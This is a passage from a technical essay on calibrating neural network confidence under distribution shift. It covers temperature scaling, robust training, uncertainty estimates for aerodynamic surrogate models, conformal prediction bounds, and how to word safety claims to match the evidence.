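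Adding noise to the validation pictures can improve a network's calibration on rotated pictures, even though noise often fails to improve its accuracy on other corruptions. Staying accurate on rotated pictures is harder because the network has to recognise rotated objects. It may only need to be less confident in general to be better calibrated on them, and any strong damage to the validation pictures will change T in a way that lowers confidence.

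If this explanation is right, the strength of the tuning noise probably matters more than its appearance. Tomani and colleagues increased the noise until accuracy fell to chance, and they made most of the geometric changes equally severe, so a temperature chosen on the noisy pictures would suit those tests. The ImageNet version of VGG19 had an ECE of only 0.057 without any adjustment. Choosing T on clean pictures lowered it to 0.045, but choosing T on noisy pictures raised it to 0.093, probably by making the network underconfident.

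For the ImageNet networks, Tomani and colleagues found that temperature scaling tuned on noisy images left calibration on clean images about as poor as with no adjustment, because a single temperature can't suit both mild and severe conditions. Isotonic regression largely avoided this problem.

They also tested on a natural shift, ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects from unusual angles and against new backgrounds. On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, tuning on noise improved a ResNet-50's calibration with every adjustment they tried. These photographs contain no added noise, so the result is evidence that the benefit isn't limited to artificial corruptions.

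### Matching the strength of the shift

If strength is the main problem, it would help to estimate how strong a new shift is before choosing T. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, do this with a batch of unlabelled pictures from the new condition:

1. Corrupt a set of labelled pictures with one known corruption at several strengths. Each strength gives a surrogate set.
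2. Find the best temperature for each surrogate set.
3. Compute the network's average confidence on the new, unlabelled pictures.
4. Use the temperature of the surrogate set with the closest average confidence.

In one example, the surrogate sets contained ImageNet pictures with six increasing levels of pixelation, and the new pictures had an elastic distortion. The fourth set matched the new pictures most closely in average confidence, and the temperature fitted to it also gave the lowest calibration error. Pixelation and elastic distortion both belong to ImageNet-C's digital family, but Salvador and colleagues also report better calibration than comparable methods on drawings and on shifts from synthetic to real images. A simpler version, which fits one temperature to all the surrogate sets together, did about as well and needs no pictures from the new condition.

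The method assumes that two conditions with the same average confidence need the same correction. Suppose a network's average confidence is 70% both in light fog and under the lamp that makes unripe fruit look orange. If it is right 65% of the time in the fog but only 20% under the lamp, no single temperature can calibrate it in both. The two-worlds argument therefore still applies, since the unlabelled pictures don't show which correction is needed.

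Some earlier methods give more weight to the labelled pictures that resemble the new ones. They estimate

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where p(x) is how common a picture like x is in the original data and q(x) is how common it is in the new condition. If a tenth of the original photographs were taken at dusk and half of the new ones are, each dusk photograph gets a weight of 5. Salvador and colleagues point out that these methods need new weights for every corruption and every strength. They also need some overlap between the two conditions. If none of the labelled photographs was taken at dusk, no weighting of them can show how accurate the network is at dusk.

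### Choosing a network on other corruptions

The best evidence against the pessimistic view comes from Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*. They trained small ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of five techniques, including none at all:

- adding Gaussian noise to the pictures
- Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels
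- training against small worst-case changes to the pixels, which they call W-DRO
- label smoothing, which moves some probability from the correct label to the others
- reweighting the training examples according to how badly the network does on them.

This gave 32 combinations, most of which they trained with eight different settings. They sorted 19 corruption types into the noise, blur, weather and digital families. They held out each family in turn and chose a network by its performance on clean pictures, on the other three families, or on the held-out family itself. The last method uses the test corruptions, so it serves only as a reference for how well selection could have done.

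In one run with noise held out, the ECE on noisy pictures was 0.266 when they chose on clean pictures, 0.027 when they chose on the other families and 0.023 when they chose on noise itself. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Held-out family | Measure | Chosen on clean pictures | Chosen on the other families | Chosen on the held-out family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | ECE | 0.261 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
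| Noise | Error | 44.7% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| Blur | ECE | 0.103 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Blur | Error | 23.2% | 14.1% | 13.8% |
| Weather | ECE | 0.048 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Weather | Error | 14.2% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Digital | ECE | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Digital | Error | 14.0% | 11.9% | 10.0% |

For noise, choosing on the other families achieved nearly all of the possible improvement in ECE but only about three quarters of that in error, so calibration carried over to an unseen family better than accuracy did. The error results were also less consistent. Hanselle and colleagues write that choosing on the other families worked better than choosing on clean pictures for every held-out family, but in one run it gave a slightly higher error on digital corruptions (13.4% against 12.3%).

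All of these tests used corruptions of medium strength, severity 3 out of 5. In a separate test, Hanselle and colleagues chose networks on the mildest corruptions of all types and tested them on the strongest. In the first run, the ECE was 0.219 when they chose on clean pictures, 0.109 when they chose on mild corruptions and 0.059 when they chose on strong ones. The corresponding error rates were 43.1%, 26.7% and 26.0%. Choosing on mild corruptions therefore gave almost the same error as choosing on strong ones, but almost twice the ECE.

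An unfamiliar corruption strength hurt calibration more than an unfamiliar corruption family, even though the selection pictures contained every type of corruption in the test. This agrees with the results on noisy tuning pictures. It is also a practical problem, because designers can choose varied corruptions in advance but can't know how severe an unexpected shift will be.

### What made the held-out results so good

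The held-out families may be less unfamiliar than they look. One of the five training techniques adds Gaussian noise, and networks trained with it account for 22 of the 36 selections that Hanselle and colleagues made on other families. Some of the networks chosen with noise held out may therefore have trained on noise. Holding out noise also leaves glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression in the selection data, and Laugros and colleagues found that training on such corruptions helps with noise. This objection is weaker for weather, which none of the training techniques matches as closely.

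A smaller weakness is that about half of the photographs used in selection also appeared in the final test with different corruptions. Hanselle and colleagues checked whether this mattered by letting all the photographs overlap, and selection achieved the same share of the possible improvement.

Comparison with the clean-picture figures also makes the other choices look better than they might against a stronger rule. The clean-picture rule for getting a low ECE under corruption was to choose the network with the lowest ECE on clean pictures, but networks that are almost equally well calibrated on clean pictures can differ greatly on others. Hanselle and colleagues also ranked the combinations by cross-entropy on clean pictures, which depends on both accuracy and confidence. In that ranking, the best combination had an average ECE of 0.076 over all 19 corruption types, compared with 0.158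 for ordinary training. Selecting on corrupted pictures would probably have a smaller advantage over this better rule.

The range of available techniques also mattered. When Hanselle and colleagues allowed only one technique at a time, choosing a network on other families gave an average ECE of 0.101, compared with the 0.043 they could have reached by choosing on the held-out family. When they allowed combinations, the figures were 0.024 and 0.022. Every network they chose on other families used both Mixup and W-DRO. This pair apparently improves calibration on most of the corruptions in the benchmark, so they only needed selection data good enough to show that a broadly useful combination was better than the alternatives.

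A combination that helps with most corruptions can still hurt on some. Averaged over the combinations, W-DRO lowered the error on 15 of the 19 corruption types but raised it by 2.6 percentage points on fog and by 6.2 on contrast. An engineer who expected mostly noise and blur would have good reason to use W-DRO, but should then expect higher error on fog.

### Calibration gains that come from accuracy

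A network's ECE can fall because its accuracy has risen, even if it hasn't become better at estimating its own reliability. Suppose a network is 90% confident on foggy pictures and right about 60% of them. If training on fog raises its accuracy to 80%, the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.10 even if its confidence stays the same. On a shift where the training doesn't improve accuracy, the gap won't shrink. AugMix's better calibration on CIFAR-10-C came with a large gain in accuracy, which probably explains some of the improvement.

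Temperature scaling doesn't have this problem because it leaves accuracy unchanged, so any improvement Tomani and colleagues found with it came from changes in confidence. In Hanselle and colleagues' experiments, both accuracy and confidence changed. When they retrained six combinations five times each, using all five techniques lowered the average error under corruption from 24.6% to 16.2% and the ECE from 0.158 to 0.035. If both networks were overconfident at every level of confidence, higher accuracy accounts for about 8 of the 12 percentage points by which ECE fell, and lower confidence for the other 4.

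Hanselle and colleagues also picked a separate network for each measure, so the best figures in the two columns may come from different networks. For example, the network with an ECE of 0.027 on noise is not necessarily the one with an error of 21.4% in the same run. However, the retrained combination shows that both measures can improve together.

In their second task, a model had poor accuracy but a fairly low ECE. They trained a reward model, which predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, on comparisons about helpfulness and tested it on comparisons about harmlessness. With ordinary training, it chose the wrong answer 49.0% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would, but its ECE was 0.081. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was wrong on only 25.1% of corrupted pictures, yet its ECE was about twice as high, at 0.159.

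### Inputs that belong to no class

Under some shifts, none of the network's labels is correct. Ovadia and colleagues ran their digit classifiers on pictures of letters. A classifier that can only output digits should spread its probability over all ten, but most of the methods they tested made confident predictions.

Low confidence on pictures that belong to none of the training classes doesn't guarantee good calibration on corrupted pictures. When Ovadia and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 classifiers pictures of house numbers, temperature scaling spread the probabilities across the classes more widely than any other method they tested, but it was worse calibrated than ensembles under strong corruption.

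Tomani and colleagues ran a similar test with the 200 ObjectNet classes that ImageNet doesn't contain. Networks whose confidence they had tuned on noisy pictures were less confident about these objects than those tuned on clean ones. Lower confidence is desirable here, but a higher temperature also lowers confidence on familiar objects. Showing that a network distinguishes unfamiliar objects from familiar ones requires comparing its confidence on the two.

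Another approach is to train the network on examples of what it should reject. Ovadia and colleagues mention methods that use a known set of outliers or add a "none of the above" class, but they left these out of their evaluation because the extra information makes them hard to compare fairly with the other methods.

Overlap is also a concern with such detectors. Suppose designers train a digit classifier to reject letters and then test it on other letters. A good score could mean that it rejects anything that isn't a digit, or only that it has learned to recognise letters. Testing it on photographs of faces would help to distinguish the two, if the designers used no faces to train it or set its rejection threshold.

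### Aerodynamics of unfamiliar cars

Engineers need similar warnings when a network predicts numbers instead of labels. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that replace slow physical simulations in engineering design. If such a network's prediction for a new shape is uncertain, the engineer can run the full simulation.

They trained networks to predict the pressure and friction of air over a car's surface. All the training cars were fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The tests also included notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and estate cars, whose rear shape differs more from a fastback's. They compared three ways of estimating uncertainty:

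- **Gaussian process.** A final layer compares each point on the car with reference points learned in training. It also estimates how large the remaining errors usually are.
- **Dropout.** The same network makes 20 predictions with different parts randomly weakened, and the spread of the predictions gives the uncertainty.
- **Ensemble.** Five separately trained networks each make a prediction, and their disagreement gives the uncertainty.

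For numerical predictions, good calibration means that a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time. Here the simulation supplies the true value. Before any correction, even on fastbacks, the intervals contained it only 90% of the time with the Gaussian process, 68% with the ensemble and 51% with dropout. Tangsali and colleagues therefore multiplied the predicted standard deviations by constants fitted on 100 other fastbacks. Like temperature scaling, this corrects the overall level of confidence but can't adjust it for a new condition.

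| Method | Coverage, fastbacks | Coverage, notchbacks | Coverage, estate cars | Rise in pressure error, estate cars | Rise in predicted uncertainty, estate cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% | 23.5% | 3.9% |
| Dropout | 94.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% | 18.3% | 2.9% |
| Ensemble | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 34.6% | 10.8% |

The coverage figures are encouraging because the ensemble's intervals contained the true value almost 95% of the time on estate cars, even though the correction used only fastbacks. But for all three methods, the pressure error rose much more than the predicted uncertainty. Both results can hold because coverage measures only how often the true value falls outside the interval, not how far outside. The coverage figures also average over pressure and three components of friction, while the last two columns are for pressure alone.

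Tangsali and colleagues compare the two rises with a growth ratio,

$$\mathrm{GR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}/\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{new}}/\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{old}}},$$

where σ is the predicted standard deviation and RMSE is the root-mean-square error. A ratio of 1 means that uncertainty and error grow in proportion. For the ensemble on estate cars, it is 1.108/1.346, or about 0.82. Multiplying every σ by the same constant changes the top and bottom of the first fraction equally, so the ratio stays at 0.82. No correction of this kind, however carefully fitted on fastbacks, can make the uncertainty respond more strongly to a new shape.

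They also tested whether the average uncertainty for a car could show that its body style was new. Their detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar car gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen fastback, so guessing would score 0.5. For notchbacks, the part of the Gaussian process's uncertainty that reflects a lack of relevant training data scored 0.452, with a 95% interval of 0.372 to 0.533. The interval includes 0.5, so the method may be no better than chance. Dropout scored 0.451 and the ensemble 0.562.

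The failure on notchbacks was fairly harmless, because the networks' pressure errors were only 4% to 5% higher on them than on fastbacks. On estate cars, where the errors rose much more, the ensemble scored 0.883 and dropout 0.650. Detection was better where a warning was more useful, though only the ensemble detected estate cars well.

Engineers usually care about drag, a single number calculated from the pressure and friction over the whole car. Tangsali and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the predicted uncertainty in drag and the actual error, and they declined to rank the methods on it. One reason is that a network can overestimate drag by a similar amount on every car, and an uncertainty that varies from car to car does not indicate this error.

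A second dataset, of simulated airflow past aircraft wing sections, shows more clearly that a method can detect a shift without estimating the errors well. The networks were trained on angles between the wing and the airflow from about −2.5 to 12.5 degrees, and the tests went up to 2.5 degrees beyond each end of that range. Tangsali and colleagues again fitted the size of the intervals on familiar cases, then divided the errors by the predicted standard deviation. The root-mean-square of these values should be 1.

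At the new angles, it was 2.0 for dropout and 4.7 for the Gaussian process. Dropout looks better here partly because it was already inaccurate at familiar angles. Its average relative error rose only from 18% to 19% at the new ones, so its uncertainty needed to increase very little to match. The Gaussian process's error rose from 8.5% to 15.0%.

The Gaussian process was nevertheless better at recognising the unfamiliar angles, with a detection score of 0.85 for its total uncertainty, against 0.77 for dropout. An engineer could have used that uncertainty to decide which wing sections needed a full simulation, but would have expected errors about a fifth of their actual size if they had relied on the intervals.

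## What could support a safety claim about unexpected conditions

Anyone who uses a network in untested conditions relies on a linking assumption, even if it is unstated. Some linking assumptions are precise enough that we can tell what they guarantee and what would make them fail.

### Treating shifts as a random sample

A polling company can learn about millions of voters from a thousand because it picks the thousand at random. A developer could try the same with shifts. Suppose a share p of the shift types that will occur would make a model fail some test, such as keeping its ECE below 0.05. If the developer draws n types at random, the model passes on all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the share of types that fail:

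$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a system passes every test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 26% after 10 tests, 18% after 15, and about 1% after 299. One failure in 15 tests raises the bound to 28%.

The 18% bound doesn't apply to a model that passed on all 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C, because Hendrycks and Dietterich chose those types rather than drawing them at random. They needed effects that software can add to a finished photograph, which excluded a new camera angle, and the bound doesn't cover types that couldn't have been drawn. Laugros and colleagues also found that the 15 types are related. If they amounted to only six independent types, the bound would be 39%.

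Reporting only the best of several versions also invalidates the bound. If 20 versions of a model each fail on 18% of shift types, each has about a 5% chance of passing all 15 types in a random sample. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes them all.

Random sampling is more realistic when somebody can list the sources of variation, such as hospitals or cameras. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) treats each client's data distribution as an independent draw from a "meta-distribution". It also lets future clients come from a somewhat different meta-distribution, though the bound is then weaker. That would help if next year's hospitals differed a little from this year's, but somebody would still have to decide how much difference to allow for.

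Even a valid bound on the share of shift types that cause failure doesn't measure how often those shifts occur or how much harm they do. A model that fails on only 1% of types could still fail on the most common condition in use.

### Limiting the size of the shift

A developer who can't list the future shifts might still assume that they will be small. Conformal prediction offers a way to turn that assumption into a guarantee. Instead of one label with a confidence, it gives a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. The simplest version works as follows:

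1. Take n labelled pictures that the model didn't train on.
2. Give each picture a score for how badly the model does on its correct label, such as 1 minus the probability of that label.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α, and find the score in place (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new picture, output every label whose score is no higher than that threshold.

With 99 pictures and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the output contains every label the model gives a probability of at least 20%. When the new picture comes from the same population as the other 99, its correct label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This holds even for a bad model, but its sets will be larger.

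The ranking argument fails under a shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, tested this on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA aerofoils. Their 90% intervals contained the true noise level 90.2% of the time on ordinary test data. When they resampled the test data to favour certain frequencies and thicknesses, coverage fell to 82.2%.

How far coverage can fall depends on the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

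$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A \lvert P(A) - Q(A) \rvert.$$

Coverage is the probability that a prediction set contains the correct label. When the data distribution changes, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, because that distance is the most that the probability of any event can differ between them. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives this bound. If coverage is 90% on the old data and the distance is at most 0.05, coverage on the new data is at least 85%.

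The bound guarantees nothing for wholly new inputs. Suppose none of the calibration pictures shows thick smoke and all the new ones do. The probability that a picture shows thick smoke then rises from 0 to 1, so the distance is 1. Subtracting 100 percentage points from 90% gives a lower bound below zero.

As in the earlier mixture calculation, average coverage can also be high when the sets fail completely in one condition. If 5% of the pictures in use are smoky and coverage on the rest stays at 90%, the sets could miss the correct label in every smoky picture and overall coverage would still be 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%.

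Coverage may still hold when a bound is empty. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which total variation can't guarantee 90% coverage at any setting, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance can. That distance compares only how often values fall below each possible threshold. Measuring it directly for the scores of correct labels requires labelled pictures from the new condition.

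Correia and Louizos partly avoid the need for labels. A classifier scores every possible label, so the correct label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores. They use this range on new, unlabelled pictures to bound the coverage gap averaged over all coverage rates. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose when nothing is known about the shift.

### Weighting the calibration data

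If the developers have inputs from the new condition, they can also try to correct the threshold. Tibshirani and colleagues weight the calibration examples by the same ratio as the earlier methods for adjusting confidence, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which favours inputs that are more common in the new condition. Example i then gets the share

$$\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}$$

of the total weight, where x is the new input. The new input's own share goes to an infinitely bad score. On the aerofoil data, this raised coverage from 82.2% to 90.8% when the researchers knew the exact weights, and to 91.0% when they estimated them from unlabelled inputs. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) calls weighting the standard tool for this kind of shift.

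Weighting can produce a warning that the data can't narrow down the answer. Suppose 99 calibration examples each have a weight of 1 and a new input has a weight of 21. The infinite score then gets 21/120 = 17.5% of the total weight. That is more than the tolerated 10%, so the output has to include every possible answer.

*KMM-CP* (2026) explains that this method, too, works only if the calibration data could have included every kind of new input. Estimated weights can hide a gap in that coverage. When Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the weights with random forests, about 2% of cases gave infinite weights. They prevented this by limiting the estimated probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which also limits how much an unfamiliar input can widen the output.

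The method also needs the relationship between input and answer to stay the same. Because the lamp makes unripe fruit look orange, weighting would give more influence to orange fruit photographed in daylight. All of that fruit was ripe, so the correction would favor labeling the unripe fruit as ripe.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) allows more general changes and bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of total variation distances. Developers can reduce the loss by giving less weight to data that differ more from the new case. If change is gradual, they might weight last year's data less than last week's, but after a sudden change they would have no similar data to favour.

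### Choosing a safety margin

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, don't need to know the direction of the shift. They choose a limit ρ on its size and make the prediction sets large enough for every shift within that limit. One of their measures of size is the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1. If coverage on the old data is β, then coverage on the new data is at least

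$$g_\rho(\beta) = \max\left\{0,\ \beta - \sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}\right\}.$$

Keeping 90% coverage under a shift of ρ = 0.01 requires about 93.5% coverage on the old data, and ρ = 0.1 requires about 97.3%, ignoring a small correction for the number of calibration examples. A developer who plans for a shift of 0.01 is still guaranteed about 82% coverage if the shift is 0.1, but only about 59% if it is 1. For wholly new inputs, the divergence between old and new inputs is infinite, so there is no reason to expect any finite margin to be enough.

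The guarantee therefore depends on choosing ρ well. Cauchois and colleagues look for groups of similar inputs in the current data where the model does badly, and choose ρ so that coverage holds there too. They reason that future data could shift as much as parts of the current data already differ, and they call this approach well motivated but heuristic. If a medical model does worst on elderly patients, the margin should help when patients become older on average, but it gives much less reason for confidence when a laboratory changes how it preserves tissue.

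### Collecting evidence in the place of use

Labelled data from the new condition make most of these assumptions unnecessary. A model may have been trained at one hospital, but if developers calibrate its prediction sets on randomly chosen labelled slides from another, the ranking argument holds for further slides from the second hospital. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) start from this approach and try to fix its main weakness, which is that coverage holds only on average.

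Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the cases it will meet and can't handle the rest. Its prediction sets could reach 90% coverage by containing every memorised answer and missing all the others. To prevent this, they split the new labelled data in two. They use one part to train an audit model, which predicts whether the original model's answer is right. They use the other part to calibrate prediction sets that use the audit model's output, so the sets can be larger where the original model is likely to be wrong.

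In one test, they trained a tumour classifier at one hospital and used it on a mixture of slides, 90% from that hospital and 10% from another. They gave each method between 200 and 2,000 labelled slides from the mixture. Every method reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on the slides where the classifier was unreliable. Auditing improved coverage on those slides without making the average prediction set much larger. Zhou and colleagues report similar results on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the pictures at very low contrast.

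One version of the method also guarantees coverage for groups defined by how reliable the original model really is. The guarantee weakens if the audit model puts cases in the wrong group:

$$\text{coverage in the group} \ \ge\ 1 - \alpha - \frac{(1+\alpha)\,P(\text{wrong group})}{P(\text{group})}.$$

Suppose the unreliable group contains 10% of slides and the audit model misplaces 2% of all slides. With α = 0.1, the guarantee for that group is 0.9 − 1.1 × 0.02/0.1 = 68%. A small overall error rate can therefore greatly weaken the guarantee for a small group. Zhou and colleagues say that a good audit model can be hard to train when labels are very scarce.

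This method doesn't help with a new condition until labels from it arrive. It then covers the population the labels came from, but that population is in effect no longer unexpected. Even then, if one slide in 1,000 has an unusual defect, 2,000 labelled slides will contain about two examples, too few to learn much about it.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, need only the new input, without a label. An ordinary Bayesian network has a fixed prior over its parameters θ, so a new input doesn't change what it believes about them, however strange the input is. Slavutsky and Blei instead use a prior that depends on the new input x*:

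$$p(y^* \mid x^*, \text{data}) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid x^*, \text{data})\, d\theta.$$

For a task with two labels, the prior favours parameters that give a high sum of the two labels' log probabilities. That sum is about −1.4 when both labels have 50% probability and −2.4 when they have 90% and 10%, so the prior pulls predictions towards 50%, including the prediction for the new input. Training labels can outweigh this pull for familiar inputs but have less influence on unfamiliar ones.

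Suppose every training photograph has the same background brightness. The training data can't show how brightness affects the answer, so many different values of the brightness coefficient fit equally well. For a photograph with a different brightness, those values give different predictions, so confidence should fall.

Slavutsky and Blei train a second network to do this adjustment. It needs examples of shifted inputs, which usually aren't available in advance, so they draw small random samples from the training data and treat each as a miniature shift. If a tenth of the training photographs were taken at dusk, some samples will contain an unusually large share of them. They prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably be close to the future data. The proof requires all but a small share of future inputs to fall in regions that the training data cover. If no training photograph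 was taken at dusk, no sample will contain one.

"Enough" can also mean a very large number. In this example, only about one in 140,000 samples of 20 photographs contains at least ten taken at dusk. Slavutsky and Blei used ten simulated environments in their image experiments, so the proof can't be the main reason for their good results there.

Those experiments were also fairly easy tests. For CIFAR-10, a tenth of the training pictures already had the corruption that affected most of the test pictures, and the reported measure was accuracy, not calibration. A small artificial test by Slavutsky and Blei is more relevant. They removed the middle of the input range from the training data and tested on the whole range. Their method had a calibration error of 0.011, compared with 0.018 to 0.099 for three others. This shows that the method can work across a gap between familiar inputs, but not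 that it works far beyond them. If the lamp makes unripe fruit look exactly like ripe fruit, the new input contains nothing that would change the prior.

### Restricting use

Developers can also limit the safety claim to a declared operating range, such as slides from one type of scanner, and use software to reject everything else. This works well when the software can check directly whether an input is within the range. For example, a scanner can write its model number into every file, so the software doesn't have to infer it from the image.

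Other limits require a detector for unusual inputs. To test a detector, developers need examples from outside the range, and they can collect only the kinds they have thought of. This problem affects both detectors trained on known outliers and detectors that measure distance from the training data.

An input's distance from the training data can also be a poor guide to whether a model will fail on it. Slavutsky and Blei describe two training sets for a model that divides inputs into two classes at some boundary. If all the training examples lie close to the boundary, the model does well even on distant inputs. If they all lie at the extremes, the model does badly on inputs in the middle. The inputs are unfamiliar in both cases, but a warning is needed only for the model trained on the extremes.

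Suppose a laboratory processes 1,000 slides, of which 50 are outside the declared range. A detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will send 40 unusual slides and about 48 ordinary ones to a pathologist, and miss 10 unusual slides. But if the 80% comes from tests on unusual stains, and the 50 slides differ because of a new preservative, the detector might miss all of them. A developer who relies on the 80% figure here is making the original linking assumption again, that success on known departures carries over to unknown ones.

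The model's own confidence can serve as the detector. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) studies selective prediction, in which a model abstains when its confidence is low. Rabanser points out that calibration alone can't fix a poor ranking of cases by confidence. A model that reports the same confidence on every slide can be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide when it should abstain. He also shows that somebody could manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny people a service while its accuracy stays high. A laboratory should therefore check some of the answers the model gives and some it withholds.

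A conservative fallback limits harm only in the cases that the detector catches, unless it works without detection. Suppose pathologists also read a random tenth of all slides, regardless of the model's or detector's output. The chance that they see none of the 50 slides with the new preservative is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They would miss most of those 50 slides, but they would probably notice that something had changed. Their readings would also supply about 200 labels after 2,000 slides, which is the size of the smallest labelled set that Zhou and colleagues tested.

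The laboratory could go further and let the model add slides to a pathologist's urgent list but never remove them from the ordinary one. If the model misses a tumour, a pathologist still reads the slide. This arrangement needs no assumption about the model's confidence under unknown shifts, as long as pathologists don't become less careful or fall behind because of false alarms. But the laboratory can't use the model to reduce the number of slides pathologists read. Some systems, such as the car in thick smoke, have no fallback this safe.

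### Wording a claim to match its evidence

Imagine a company that sells a tumour classifier. It has measured a low ECE on 15 artificial corruptions and writes:

> The model's confidence remains reliable under distribution shift, including conditions it has never seen.

The tests support a statement about those 15 corruptions at the tested strengths. Nothing supports the second half of the sentence. With more evidence and a narrower promise, the company could write:

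> In June 2026, we drew 20 hospitals at random from the 400 that use scanner A and tested one fixed version of the model on 500 random slides from each. Its ECE was at most 0.05 at all 20. We are 95% confident that no more than 14% of the 400 hospitals would have failed this test. The software rejects slides from other scanners. Pathologists re-read a random tenth of all slides. If a hospital changes how it prepares slides, or the re-readings there show a clear rise in errors, we suspend this claim for that hospital until we have tested the model there again. We make no claim about the model's confidence in conditions that didn't occur at these hospitals in June 2026.

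The 14% comes from the formula for n passed shifts, with each hospital counted as one shift. Each of the main promises is supported by different evidence and can fail in a different way.

| Promise | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 14% of the hospitals would fail | 20 random hospitals, all of which passed | Some hospitals refused to take part, or the company tried several versions and reported the best |
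| The model reads only slides from scanner A | The scanner's model number in each file | Files with a missing or wrong number |
| Errors will come to light | Random re-reading | Pathologists see the model's answer first and tend to agree with it |

The claim could still be false at a hospital for a while before anyone noticed. Suppose a hospital processes 200 slides a week and changes its preservative without telling the company, and the model's error rate rises from 5% to 30%. Pathologists re-read about 20 of those slides each week, so they would find around six errors in the first week instead of the usual one. By then the model would have misread about 60 slides, about 54 of which nobody had re-read.
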